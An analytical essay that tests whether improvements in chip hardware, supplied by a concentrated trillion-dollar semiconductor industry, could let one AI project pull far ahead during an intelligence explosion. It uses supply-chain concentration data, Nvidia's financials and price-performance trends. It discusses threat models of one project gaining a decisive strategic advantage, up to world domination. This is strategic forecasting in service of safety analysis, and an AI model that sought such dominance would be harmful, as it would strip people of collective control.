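# Hardware improvement as a trillion-dollar business, and whether it could put one AI project far ahead

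## The argument and the background it needs

AI systems run on specialised chips, which the semiconductor industry steadily improves. The industry sells more than a trillion dollars' worth of goods a year and supplies almost every organisation that builds AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors depend on a short chain of shared suppliers. More and faster chips make AI more capable, but some writers have argued that a leap in chip technology would not put one developer far ahead, because a company that sells a better chip to every developer speeds them all up and leaves their order unchanged.

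One AI developer may be slightly or far ahead of another. It may have three times the computing power, for example, or reach each new level of capability eight months earlier. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme lead a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises this as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether one project could get far ahead matters most in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that might begin once AI systems can design better AI systems, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

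### Five premises

The case against a hardware-driven lead runs as follows.

1. Hardware improvement comes from an industry far larger than any single AI project.
2. The firms in that industry profit by selling to many developers.
3. Rival developers therefore get each improvement at about the same time and at about the same price.
4. Equal access leaves the developers' positions relative to one another unchanged.
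5. All of this holds during very rapid progress too.

Conclusion: hardware improvement does not put one project far ahead.

This argument is a reconstruction, since several authors hold parts of it but none sets out the whole. The point about selling appears in a guest passage that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote for Grace's post. He observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. A technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it, so a small group that invents something tends to sell or lease it. The point about shared hardware appears in a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. Virtually everyone in AI now uses machines for multiplying matrices, and work on that one kind of machine could speed up progress for everyone. The post is mainly about whether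 other approaches to AI still get a fair chance, so it supports premise 3 only in passing. The nearest source on rapid progress is *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, in which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect power to spread more widely if an explosion depends on better chips than if it runs on software alone.

The wider dispute about runaway projects is older. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the economist Robin Hanson expected a gradual takeoff with many inventors. Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff would widen the gap between the first project and the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Grace's post, replied to doubters that a few hundred Spaniards with local allies had twice conquered empires of millions.

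Premises 1 and 2 describe an industry, and anyone can check them against company accounts and order books. The "therefore" in premise 3 is loose, because a firm can want many customers and still serve some of them first. Premise 4 is close to arithmetic, and premise 5 is a forecast.

### Compute and what a dollar buys

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer can perform. Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI* that people also use the word for the chips themselves, or for chips and software together, but the amount of calculation matters most for comparing developers. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it each time a user sends a request. Engineers call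 running the model inference. Inference for a popular model can cost more in total than training.

Most of this compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally a chip for computer graphics, which carries out many small calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialised design. *Compute Governance* cites an estimate that AI-specialised chips are up to a thousand times as efficient as general-purpose ones, a gain that would have taken ordinary processors about twenty years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Vipra and Myers West, a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on accelerators from an older manufacturing generation as on leading ones. That figure dates from 2023 and the multiple will have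 changed, but a developer stuck with old chips is still at a large disadvantage. This is why it matters to the argument that rivals get new chips at about the same time.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. It rises when a new chip does more work for the same price, or when an existing chip gets cheaper. A merchant chip is sold to any buyer who can pay and may lawfully buy it; Nvidia and AMD sell merchant accelerators. An in-house chip is designed by an AI developer or cloud company for its own use, often with outside help. For example, Broadcom co-designs proprietary chips with large data-centre operators such as Google and Apple, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). In-house chips are the obvious candidate for an exception to the argument, because their owner need not sell them.

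With these terms the arithmetic behind premise 4 is short. Let *p* stand for price-performance, and let two developers spend *A* and *B* dollars on new chips. They get *pA* and *pB* of compute, and the ratio between them is *pA/pB*, or simply *A/B*. Price-performance cancels out. If one developer spends $20 billion and the other $10 billion, the first gets twice as much compute as the second, and it still gets twice as much after a tenfold improvement in chips. (The absolute gap between them does grow tenfold, which matters if some capability appears only above a fixed amount of compute.)

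The cancellation fails if one developer receives new chips later than its rival. Suppose that price-performance doubles every *T* months and the delay is *d* months. The rival's dollar then buys 2^(*d/T*) times as much computing. With a doubling every 24 months, a three-month delay means the rival's dollar buys about 9 percent more, which hardly anyone would call a decisive advantage. If price-performance doubled every three months, the same delay would mean it buys twice as much. These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument needs premise 5 as a separate step because sales practices that are harmless at today's pace might not stay harmless if chips improved faster.

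### From the lithography machine to the AI developer

Many companies help produce an accelerator before a developer uses it. The first one relevant here is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that the most advanced chips require. ASML sells its scanners to chip manufacturers and does not make chips itself.

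The next firm is the foundry, which buys scanners, other equipment and blank silicon wafers, and manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The dominant foundry is TSMC, based in Taiwan, which has about 92 percent of the world's leading-edge logic manufacturing. An accelerator also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory into a single working part, and TSMC sells most of this service too.

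Nvidia, which designs the great majority of AI chips, places its orders early in this sequence but receives the physical chips late in it. It designs the circuits with specialised software, pays other companies to make the chips, and sells the finished accelerators. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, buy accelerators in bulk, install them in data centres and rent them out. At the end of the chain, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy or rent that compute and sell access to their models.

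Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated the steps are. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. United States agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

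| Step | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

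For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, 86 percent, which on its own implies an index of about 7,400 or more. The shares are mostly market-tracker estimates for 2025 and shift from quarter to quarter. The bottom row is the least reliable because it counts usage only on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models. Still, the pattern is strong enough to hold despite such errors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the same concentration when it proposes to police AI by monitoring the production of memory and logic chips, though it adds that China's own supply chain is emerging.

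So a few sellers supply a larger number of competing developers, which supports premise 3 in one respect. A developer that designs its own chip doesn't have to buy from Nvidia, but it still needs advanced manufacturing, packaging and memory, which very few companies supply. An improvement at TSMC or SK Hynix can therefore reach both merchant and in-house chips.

The same narrowness also lets a sole supplier, or its government, block sales. Akimitsu distinguishes an input's price from its availability. When an input's price rises slightly, the percentage rise in the product's cost is the input's percentage rise multiplied by its share of that cost. Gallium, a metal of which China produces about 99 percent of the primary supply, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. If its share were a tenth of a percent, a tenfold price rise would add less than 1 percent to the chip's cost. But a chipmaker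 that ran out of gallium could not make the chip at any price. For inputs like this, equal prices are little evidence that developers have equal access.

Some firms also play more than one role. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications, as Google does. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns that such a company can reserve scarce processors for itself while competing with its customers. Further up the chain, leading foundries give their largest customers priority for capacity, which *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) lists among the obstacles facing new chip designers. Hardware firms can still profit from many buyers under both practices, but the practices weaken the inference that those buyers have equal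 access, especially in a shortage, when a customer's place in the queue can matter more than the posted price.

### Better chips, more chips, and the chips already installed

"Hardware" covers three things that affect who gets ahead in very different ways: better chips, more chips, and control of installed chips. Better chips each do more calculation, and they come from research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Davidson and colleagues call this chip technology. More chips come from building and running more factories, which they call chip production. The two overlap slightly, since a better manufacturing process can also get more chips out of the same factory. Control of installed chips depends on ownership and contracts, which determine who can currently use the accelerators already in data centres.

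The five premises are about better chips. They are also somewhat relevant to having more chips, because a factory sells its extra output much as it sold its earlier output, and the developer with the larger budget can buy more of it. They give no reason to think that installed chips are evenly shared.

The effect of a better chip on a developer's lead depends partly on how much compute each side has already installed. Suppose one developer has 400 units of compute and its rival has 100, a ratio of four. Both spend the same sum on a better chip, and each gains 200 units. The totals are now 600 and 300, so the ratio has fallen to two. Hardware improvement has helped the follower, which is a stronger result than the argument's conclusion, but this depends on equal spending. If the leader spends four times as much as its rival and gains 800 units, the ratio stays at four.

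By contrast, a developer that finds a more efficient way to train its software can apply it at once to every chip it controls and keep the method secret. If the method doubles what a unit of compute achieves, the developer with 400 units has in effect 800, against its rival's 100, even though neither has bought more chips. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the owners of existing chips and algorithms to control an explosion that runs on software alone, and power could end up in one country or even one company. If progress also needs better chips, those owners would still have direct control, but they would depend on chip firms in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would gain influence as a result.

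Which of these matters most depends on timing. Davidson and colleagues say factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks. They estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take roughly twelve months, based on the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue up to early 2025. New factories take years. A project that got far ahead within a few months would therefore do so mainly on chips it already controlled, and too few better chips would reach its rivals in time to close the gap.

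## What the trillion dollars measures

Premise 1 compares an industry with a single AI project, and the result depends on which sum of money measures the industry. The trillion dollars is the value of chips sold in a year. It is easy to confuse with three other large sums. Capital spending is what cloud companies and AI developers pay for data centres and the machines in them. Research and development (R&D) spending is what chip firms pay to improve their products. Stock-market value is the price investors put on the chip firms.

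### Where a hundred dollars goes

For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, operating expenses of $9.2 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing the goods, was 74.8 percent. So when a cloud company spends $100 on Nvidia's products, about $25 covers production, including what Nvidia pays its suppliers for manufacturing and memory. About $8 covers operating expenses, which include R&D, sales and administration, and the remaining $67 is operating income.

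The cloud company records the $100 as capital spending, and Nvidia records the same $100 as revenue. A memory maker then records its part of the $25 as a chip sale. Adding these figures together counts some of the money two or three times.

Nvidia spends at most $8 of each $100 on research. At the latest quarter's rate, its operating expenses would come to about $37 billion over a full year, and R&D is only part of that. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share purchases and dividends, three times its operating expenses for that quarter. Revenue rose by 103 percent over the year and operating expenses by 57 percent, so sales growth overstates the increase in Nvidia's work on better chips.

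Nvidia also signs contracts for research that don't immediately appear in its yearly spending. In November 2025, it had $26.0 billion of multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud companies, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier, according to a company statement carried by Boardroom Alpha. The $26.0 billion is not a one-year research budget, because it covers several years and supports both Nvidia's R&D and DGX Cloud, its computing service for customers.

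Stock-market value is the least reliable guide to hardware progress. It equals the number of shares multiplied by the latest price, and the price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion and earnings of $2.70 per share imply about 24 billion shares. A $10 change in the share price therefore changes Nvidia's market value by about $240 billion, more than six times its annual operating expenses, even if its chips stay the same.

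A chip firm's shares can even do badly because hardware is getting cheaper. Paul Christiano expected something like this in a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a much more sudden takeoff than Christiano does (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano put Nvidia's markup at about tenfold. He thought that competition would erode it, making compute cheaper, and that Nvidia's shares would lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. The erosion is hard to see so far. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent means that it charges roughly four times its production cost across all its products. Christiano may have been measuring the markup differently, but four times cost is still a large markup.

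### What chip companies sell

The standard figures for chip sales come from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies that compiles monthly shipment data. It published its latest forecast on 1 December 2026. Libnanews (2026) gives the figures for total sales, memory chips and logic chips, which process data and include AI accelerators. The row for other chips and the growth rates below are calculated from those figures.

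| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 1,023.3 | 1,534.8 | 345% |
| Logic | 299.5 | 464.5 | 690.7 | 55% |
| All other chips | 266.1 | 315.4 | 373.1 | 19% |
| Total | 795.6 | 1,803.2 | 2,598.6 | 127% |

The industry now sells well over a trillion dollars of chips a year. The 2026 column consists largely of completed sales, since three quarters of the year were over when WSTS revised it. Chen (2026), in *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, reports third-quarter sales of $517.7 billion, up 24.1 percent from the second quarter.

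Memory accounts for most of that margin. Its sales rise by $793 billion in 2026, about 79 percent of the total increase. Sales of everything else grow 38 percent, from $566 billion to $780 billion, which is still a very good year. If memory sales had stayed at their 2025 level, the 2026 total would be about $1.01 trillion, barely above the trillion dollars now used as shorthand for the industry's size.

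Forecasters did not expect the market to grow this much. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches $1T in 2026* (2025) put the 2026 market slightly below a trillion dollars. Six months later, WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) raised the figure to $1,511 billion, and the December revision added another $292 billion, three quarters of it in memory chips.

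Estimates of non-memory sales have been steadier. In April the research firm IDC (2026) forecast $693.5 billion for 2026. The June WSTS tables imply $707 billion, and the December tables $780 billion. Non-memory sales are the better measure of the industry's lasting size because they depend less on a single surge in prices.

The 2027 column deserves more caution. WSTS raised its 2027 total by 36 percent between June and December, and a forecast that rises so far in six months could fall again. According to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026), this might happen if stricter American rules on data centres slow construction or if Nvidia's customers run short of cash. However, many chipmakers have signed long-term agreements with their customers, mostly for GPUs and memory, and people in the industry expect these to steady the market.

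### Higher prices and more chips

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it can double without any factory making more chips. WSTS attributes the jump in memory revenue to demand from AI data centres for fast, high-capacity memory and to higher average selling prices. Its December table contains no forecast of how many chips the industry will ship. If prices had stayed the same, factories would have had to ship about four and a half times as much memory as the year before to produce the jump.

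An earlier forecast allows a rough separation of the two causes. In April, the market research firm Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue to rise from $216.3 billion in 2025 to $633.3 billion in 2026, a factor of 2.93. The two main kinds of memory are DRAM, which a processor uses as working memory while it runs, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. DRAM includes HBM. Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise by 125 percent, a factor of 2.25, and NAND prices by 234 percent, a factor of 3.34.

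The average price rise for memory as a whole should lie somewhere between those two. Dividing the revenue factor by each price factor gives the range for quantity:

- with the DRAM price rise, 2.93 / 2.25 = 1.30, or 30 percent more memory;
- with the NAND price rise, 2.93 / 3.34 = 0.88, or 12 percent less.

So Gartner's numbers imply that a near tripling of revenue came with a change in output of between minus 12 and plus 30 percent. The revenue forecasts have grown a great deal since April, and the full-year split between price and quantity may differ. The average price also rises when buyers switch to a more expensive product such as HBM, so part of the extra money buys something better. Even so, price must explain much more of the increase than quantity.

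Prices rose this far because new factories take years to build, and buyers who want memory sooner can only outbid one another for what existing factories produce. Spending on chipmaking machines roughly indicates how fast the industry is adding capacity. The industry association SEMI (2026) reports record equipment billings of $48.84 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier, but chip sales are growing nearly three times as fast. Much of the new equipment also won't affect output until after 2026.

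AI developers may still receive many more chips than before, because high prices drive other buyers away. Evertiq's *Gartner* (2026) reported that Gartner expected rising memory prices to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028, with no meaningful price relief before late 2027. A factory can supply much more memory for AI servers by supplying less for phones, even if its total output hardly changes.

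Revenue is an equally poor measure of quality. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips at the same prices, but each did twice as much calculation, price-performance would double and revenue would stay the same. By contrast, if memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a server and its price rises by 125 percent, the server costs 25 percent more to build and calculates no faster. Some of the 2026 boom therefore worsens price-performance even though it increases the industry's sales.

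### How much of the money comes from AI

Most chips go into products that have little to do with AI. In August Gartner (2026) forecast that AI data centres would account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030. It forecast total chip revenue of $1,555 billion for 2026, which makes the AI data centre share about $568 billion. That includes ordinary processors, networking chips and power-management chips as well as accelerators and memory. In April Gartner had put "AI semiconductors" at around 30 percent of the market, but that category may be narrower, so the two percentages do not show how quickly the share is growing. High memory prices also inflate both percentages, because they are shares of revenue.

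Nvidia alone receives a large part of this money. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, 110 percent more than a year earlier and about 93 percent of the company's revenue. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). With the three quarters already reported, that would bring the fiscal year to about $424 billion, more than half of what the entire chip industry sold in 2025. (Nvidia sells complete systems that contain other firms' memory, so its revenue does not fit neatly inside any one row of the WSTS table.)

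What customers pay Nvidia is a lower limit on their capital spending. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. At that rate, hyperscalers pay Nvidia about $240 billion a year. Their total capital spending must be higher, because they also buy buildings, power equipment and chips from other suppliers. In April, Gartner expected their investment in AI infrastructure to grow by more than 50 percent in 2026.

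Some figures for AI infrastructure are much larger. In November 2025 Nvidia's executives told investors that the whole industry would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). This forecast comes from the company with the most to gain from that spending. It also covers much more than chips, so it is not directly comparable with the WSTS totals.

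### Whether one project is still small

Premise 1 looked safest in 2021, when Christiano estimated that hardware R&D cost around $100 billion a year and AI R&D about $10 billion. Both numbers were guesses made in a chat, but the ten-to-one ratio is a useful starting point. If all AI research cost a tenth as much as hardware research, a single AI project was tiny compared with the chip industry.

Five years later, the answer depends on the measure. The table compares the sums described above with a hypothetical project's compute spending of $50 billion a year, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. It shows quarterly figures as annual rates.

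| Yearly sum for comparison | Size | A $50 billion project as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All chip sales, 2026 (WSTS) | $1,803 billion | 3% |
| Chip sales for AI data centres (Gartner) | $568 billion | 9% |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | $430 billion | 12% |
| Chipmaking equipment (SEMI) | $195 billion | 26% |
| Hardware R&D (Christiano's 2021 guess) | $100 billion | 50% |
| Nvidia's operating expenses | $37 billion | 135% |

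The premise holds easily when the comparison is with sales, since a project would have to spend $180 billion a year on compute to equal even a tenth of the chip market. It is much weaker when the comparison is with R&D. Hardware R&D has presumably grown since 2021, which would lower the 50 percent, but it would have to reach $500 billion a year for the project to be as small by comparison as all AI research was in Christiano's estimate.

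The largest real buyers have already passed the bottom row. If six companies made up Nvidia's hyperscale group, at least one of them paid Nvidia $10 billion or more in the latest quarter, which exceeds Nvidia's operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Google is a hyperscaler that also develops frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to place because a developer that rents compute pays a cloud company a yearly fee, while the cloud company pays for the machines up front. A fair comparison with Google would spread its capital spending over the working life of its chips and leave out the compute that serves its search and advertising customers, because that compute does nothing for its position in AI research.

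A compute budget is also a different kind of spending from R&D. The $50 billion buys finished chips and electricity, and a project that spends it all this way has nothing left for improving hardware. To improve chips privately, it would need engineers, access to factories, and experience comparable to what chip firms have built up over decades. Christiano's argument depends on this accumulated experience, because he thinks it is easier to improve things that people have spent little money on. In his account, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved so much on earlier programs because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Chip manufacturing passed that stage long ago. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with him about almost everything else that evening, granted that it is hard to make a chip with 50 percent better transistors before TSMC does.

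Yudkowsky objected that an industry can be large overall and still neglect some areas. He thought Google's TPUs were a significant jump over GPUs, and that a specialised chip might matter enormously for one crucial use while the industry as a whole advanced smoothly. Christiano replied that TPUs were basically the same as GPUs and probably a bit worse. Christiano may be right about TPUs, but Yudkowsky's objection still holds, because nobody can infer from an industry's total sales how much it has spent on any particular kind of chip.

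Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion of R&D in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Chip revenue in 2026 looks a little like such a jump. But equipment billings and Nvidia's operating expenses, which are closer measures of real effort, grew by 45 percent and 57 percent respectively. That is fast for a mature industry but far from tenfold.

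The finances of the biggest customers have changed most since 2021. At Nvidia's current margins, a developer that spent $50 billion a year on Nvidia's products would contribute about $33 billion to Nvidia's operating profit, nearly as much as Nvidia spends on research, sales and administration together. The developer could instead use that money to fund a chip-design team as large as Nvidia's. It would still depend on the same few manufacturers and memory makers as its rivals. So premise 1 remains true of the supply chain as a whole, but a single rich project's budget is no longer small compared with that of the leading chip designer.

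## What a hardware improvement is and why many firms make it

Design is only part of what makes one chip better than another. The rest comes from manufacturing, memory, packaging and wiring, and different companies do most of the work on each. A project that hired as many chip designers as Nvidia therefore might not have better chips than its rivals.

### Where the extra speed comes from

Smaller transistors are the oldest source of improvement. A transistor is an electrical switch, and making it smaller lets a foundry fit more of them into the same area of silicon and reduces the energy each one needs. TSMC does most of this manufacturing for AI chips, using machines from ASML.

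Chip designers decide what to build with the transistors. An ordinary processor devotes much of its area to circuits that fetch and schedule instructions. AI models mostly use matrix multiplication, which repeats the same simple arithmetic over large grids of numbers, so designers can replace many of those circuits with specialised arithmetic units. Nvidia's version, the tensor core, multiplies small blocks of numbers in one step, while an ordinary unit multiplies one pair at a time.

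Using shorter numbers also makes chips faster. A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and a shorter string is less precise but needs a smaller circuit and less memory. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to a rule of thumb in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip about eight times faster, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Part of this gain came from AI developers, who had to find ways to run models on such imprecise numbers.

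Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, a piece of a word, for a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 accelerator reads 3.35 terabytes a second and does roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The reading therefore takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.07 milliseconds, so doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would hardly make it faster at this job.

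Serving many users at once eases the problem, because each reading of the model from memory then serves all of them, but it doesn't always remove it. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, finds that Nvidia's new Rubin chips can do at least 56 times as much low-precision arithmetic as its A100 of 2020 but have only 11 times the memory bandwidth.

Packaging determines how much silicon and memory can work together as one chip. A lithography scanner can print only about 8.6 square centimetres in one exposure, so designers usually make larger processors by joining separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Big models run on many accelerators that constantly exchange results, so the links between chips similarly affect how many can work together. On the H100, Nvidia's own link, NVLink, carries seven times as much data as the standard PCI Express connection,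 according to a research summary on Longterm Wiki.

A data centre's fixed supply of electricity limits how much calculation it can do. If its chips do 40 percent more calculation per watt, the same building can do 40 percent more.

No company leads in all of these areas, and progress in one helps little if another falls behind. Venkat Somala reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that packaging and HBM, rather than processor dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. A project that secretly invented a much better arithmetic unit would still have had to wait for packaging and HBM.

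### From the H100 to the B200

Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, show how these sources of improvement combine. The memory figures and the B200's 4-bit speed below come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The H100's speed is calculated from Epoch AI's figures for its price and performance per dollar, and the B200's 8-bit speed from the halving rule. The other rows are Nvidia's specifications.

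| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies in one chip | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Trillion operations per second, 8-bit | about 2,000 | about 4,500 | 2.3 |
| Trillion operations per second, shortest format | about 2,000 (8-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) | 4.5 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 180 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Link to other chips, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
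| Power, watts | 700 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

The largest gain in arithmetic is a factor of 4.5. The second die contributes a factor of 2 and the 4-bit format another 2, which leaves about 1.13 for everything that changed inside each die. TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors can explain at most part of that 1.13. Nearly all of this generation's gain came from packaging and number formats. Memory and links had to grow by similar amounts, or the extra arithmetic capacity would often have gone unused.

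Much of the gain also costs money. Two dies take twice as much silicon. The B200 also draws 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so at equal precision it does only about 1.6 times as much computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB200, the version that Nvidia pairs with its own general-purpose processor, bought 1.76 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. That estimate leaves out the gain from 4-bit numbers, so a buyer who could use them would get more per dollar.

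### Measured rates and advertised ones

Epoch AI's latest analysis estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch divided the total performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36 to 66 percent, because the series has only twelve quarters and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved to the chip generation that includes the GB200. Since the early 2010s, it has risen 32 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. The series ends with 2025, so it does not cover the further rise in 2026 in the price of memory, an AI chip's most expensive component.

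Epoch AI's November 2026 overview reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40 percent a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in about two years, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of 29 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also gives a doubling time of about two years. The true rate is probably between 29 and 40 percent a year.

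Chip vendors advertise much faster progress. Under Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, GPU speed doubles every 1.08 years, which would make GPUs about 600 times faster in a decade. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, which amounts to about a 28-fold increase in a decade.

The choice of number format explains part of the gap. A vendor can compare a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 8-bit speed, as in the factor of 4.5 above. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic for every chip, which makes chips of different ages comparable but misses the faster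 formats newer ones offer. Chips also get faster every generation at a fixed precision. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put the growth in 16-bit speed at 36 percent a year.

Vendors also tend to leave out price, and they can pick a task that suits the new product or compare a whole rack of new chips and software with an older setup. These comparisons may be accurate for a customer who runs exactly that task, but they overstate progress on other work. Jason Li estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. His index counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, so a measure of peak arithmetic alone can understate progress on some work.

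### Spending and price-performance

A buyer's compute depends on how much it spends and what each dollar buys, which gives an exact rule:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Suppose spending grows by a factor of 1.77 in a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.4. The compute bought then grows by a factor of 1.77 × 1.4 = 2.48. A buyer who paid $10 billion for 10 units last year pays $17.7 billion this year and gets 24.8 units.

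The real figures are close to these. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute of newly sold chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49, so spending grows by a factor of about 1.7. Single years can differ considerably from this trend. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on the chips Epoch AI tracks rose from about $120 billion to $196 billion, a factor of 1.63, while the average dollar bought 1.91 times as much compute. Buyers therefore got about 3.1 times as much compute, and better chips contributed more to the increase than bigger budgets did.

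Better chips have contributed less to the growth in compute for the largest training runs than using more chips or training longer. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that better chips account for about 27 percent of that growth, more chips for 40 percent, and longer training for 33 percent.

The same rule applies to each developer. Epoch AI estimates, on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times. At equal price-performance, Anthropic's compute therefore grows by a third more each year than OpenAI's. (Cloud contracts differ, so the same dollar may not buy quite the same compute from every provider.)

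### The research effort behind Moore's law

Steady improvement in chips has required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) used Moore's law as a leading example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured output by the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by about 35 percent a year. They measured input by the "effective number of researchers", which is the total R&D spending of chip firms and their equipment suppliers divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because R&D money also pays for equipment and materials.

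Research productivity in their model is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. The growth rate had stayed about the same since the early 1970s, while the number of researchers needed to sustain it had risen more than 18-fold. Research productivity had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

Growth of 35 percent a year doubles density every 2.3 years. If the 18-fold rise in research effort took about 43 years, effort doubled roughly every ten years, so each doubling of effort went with four or five doublings of density. The extra research was still worthwhile, but only an industry with fast-growing sales could keep doubling it.

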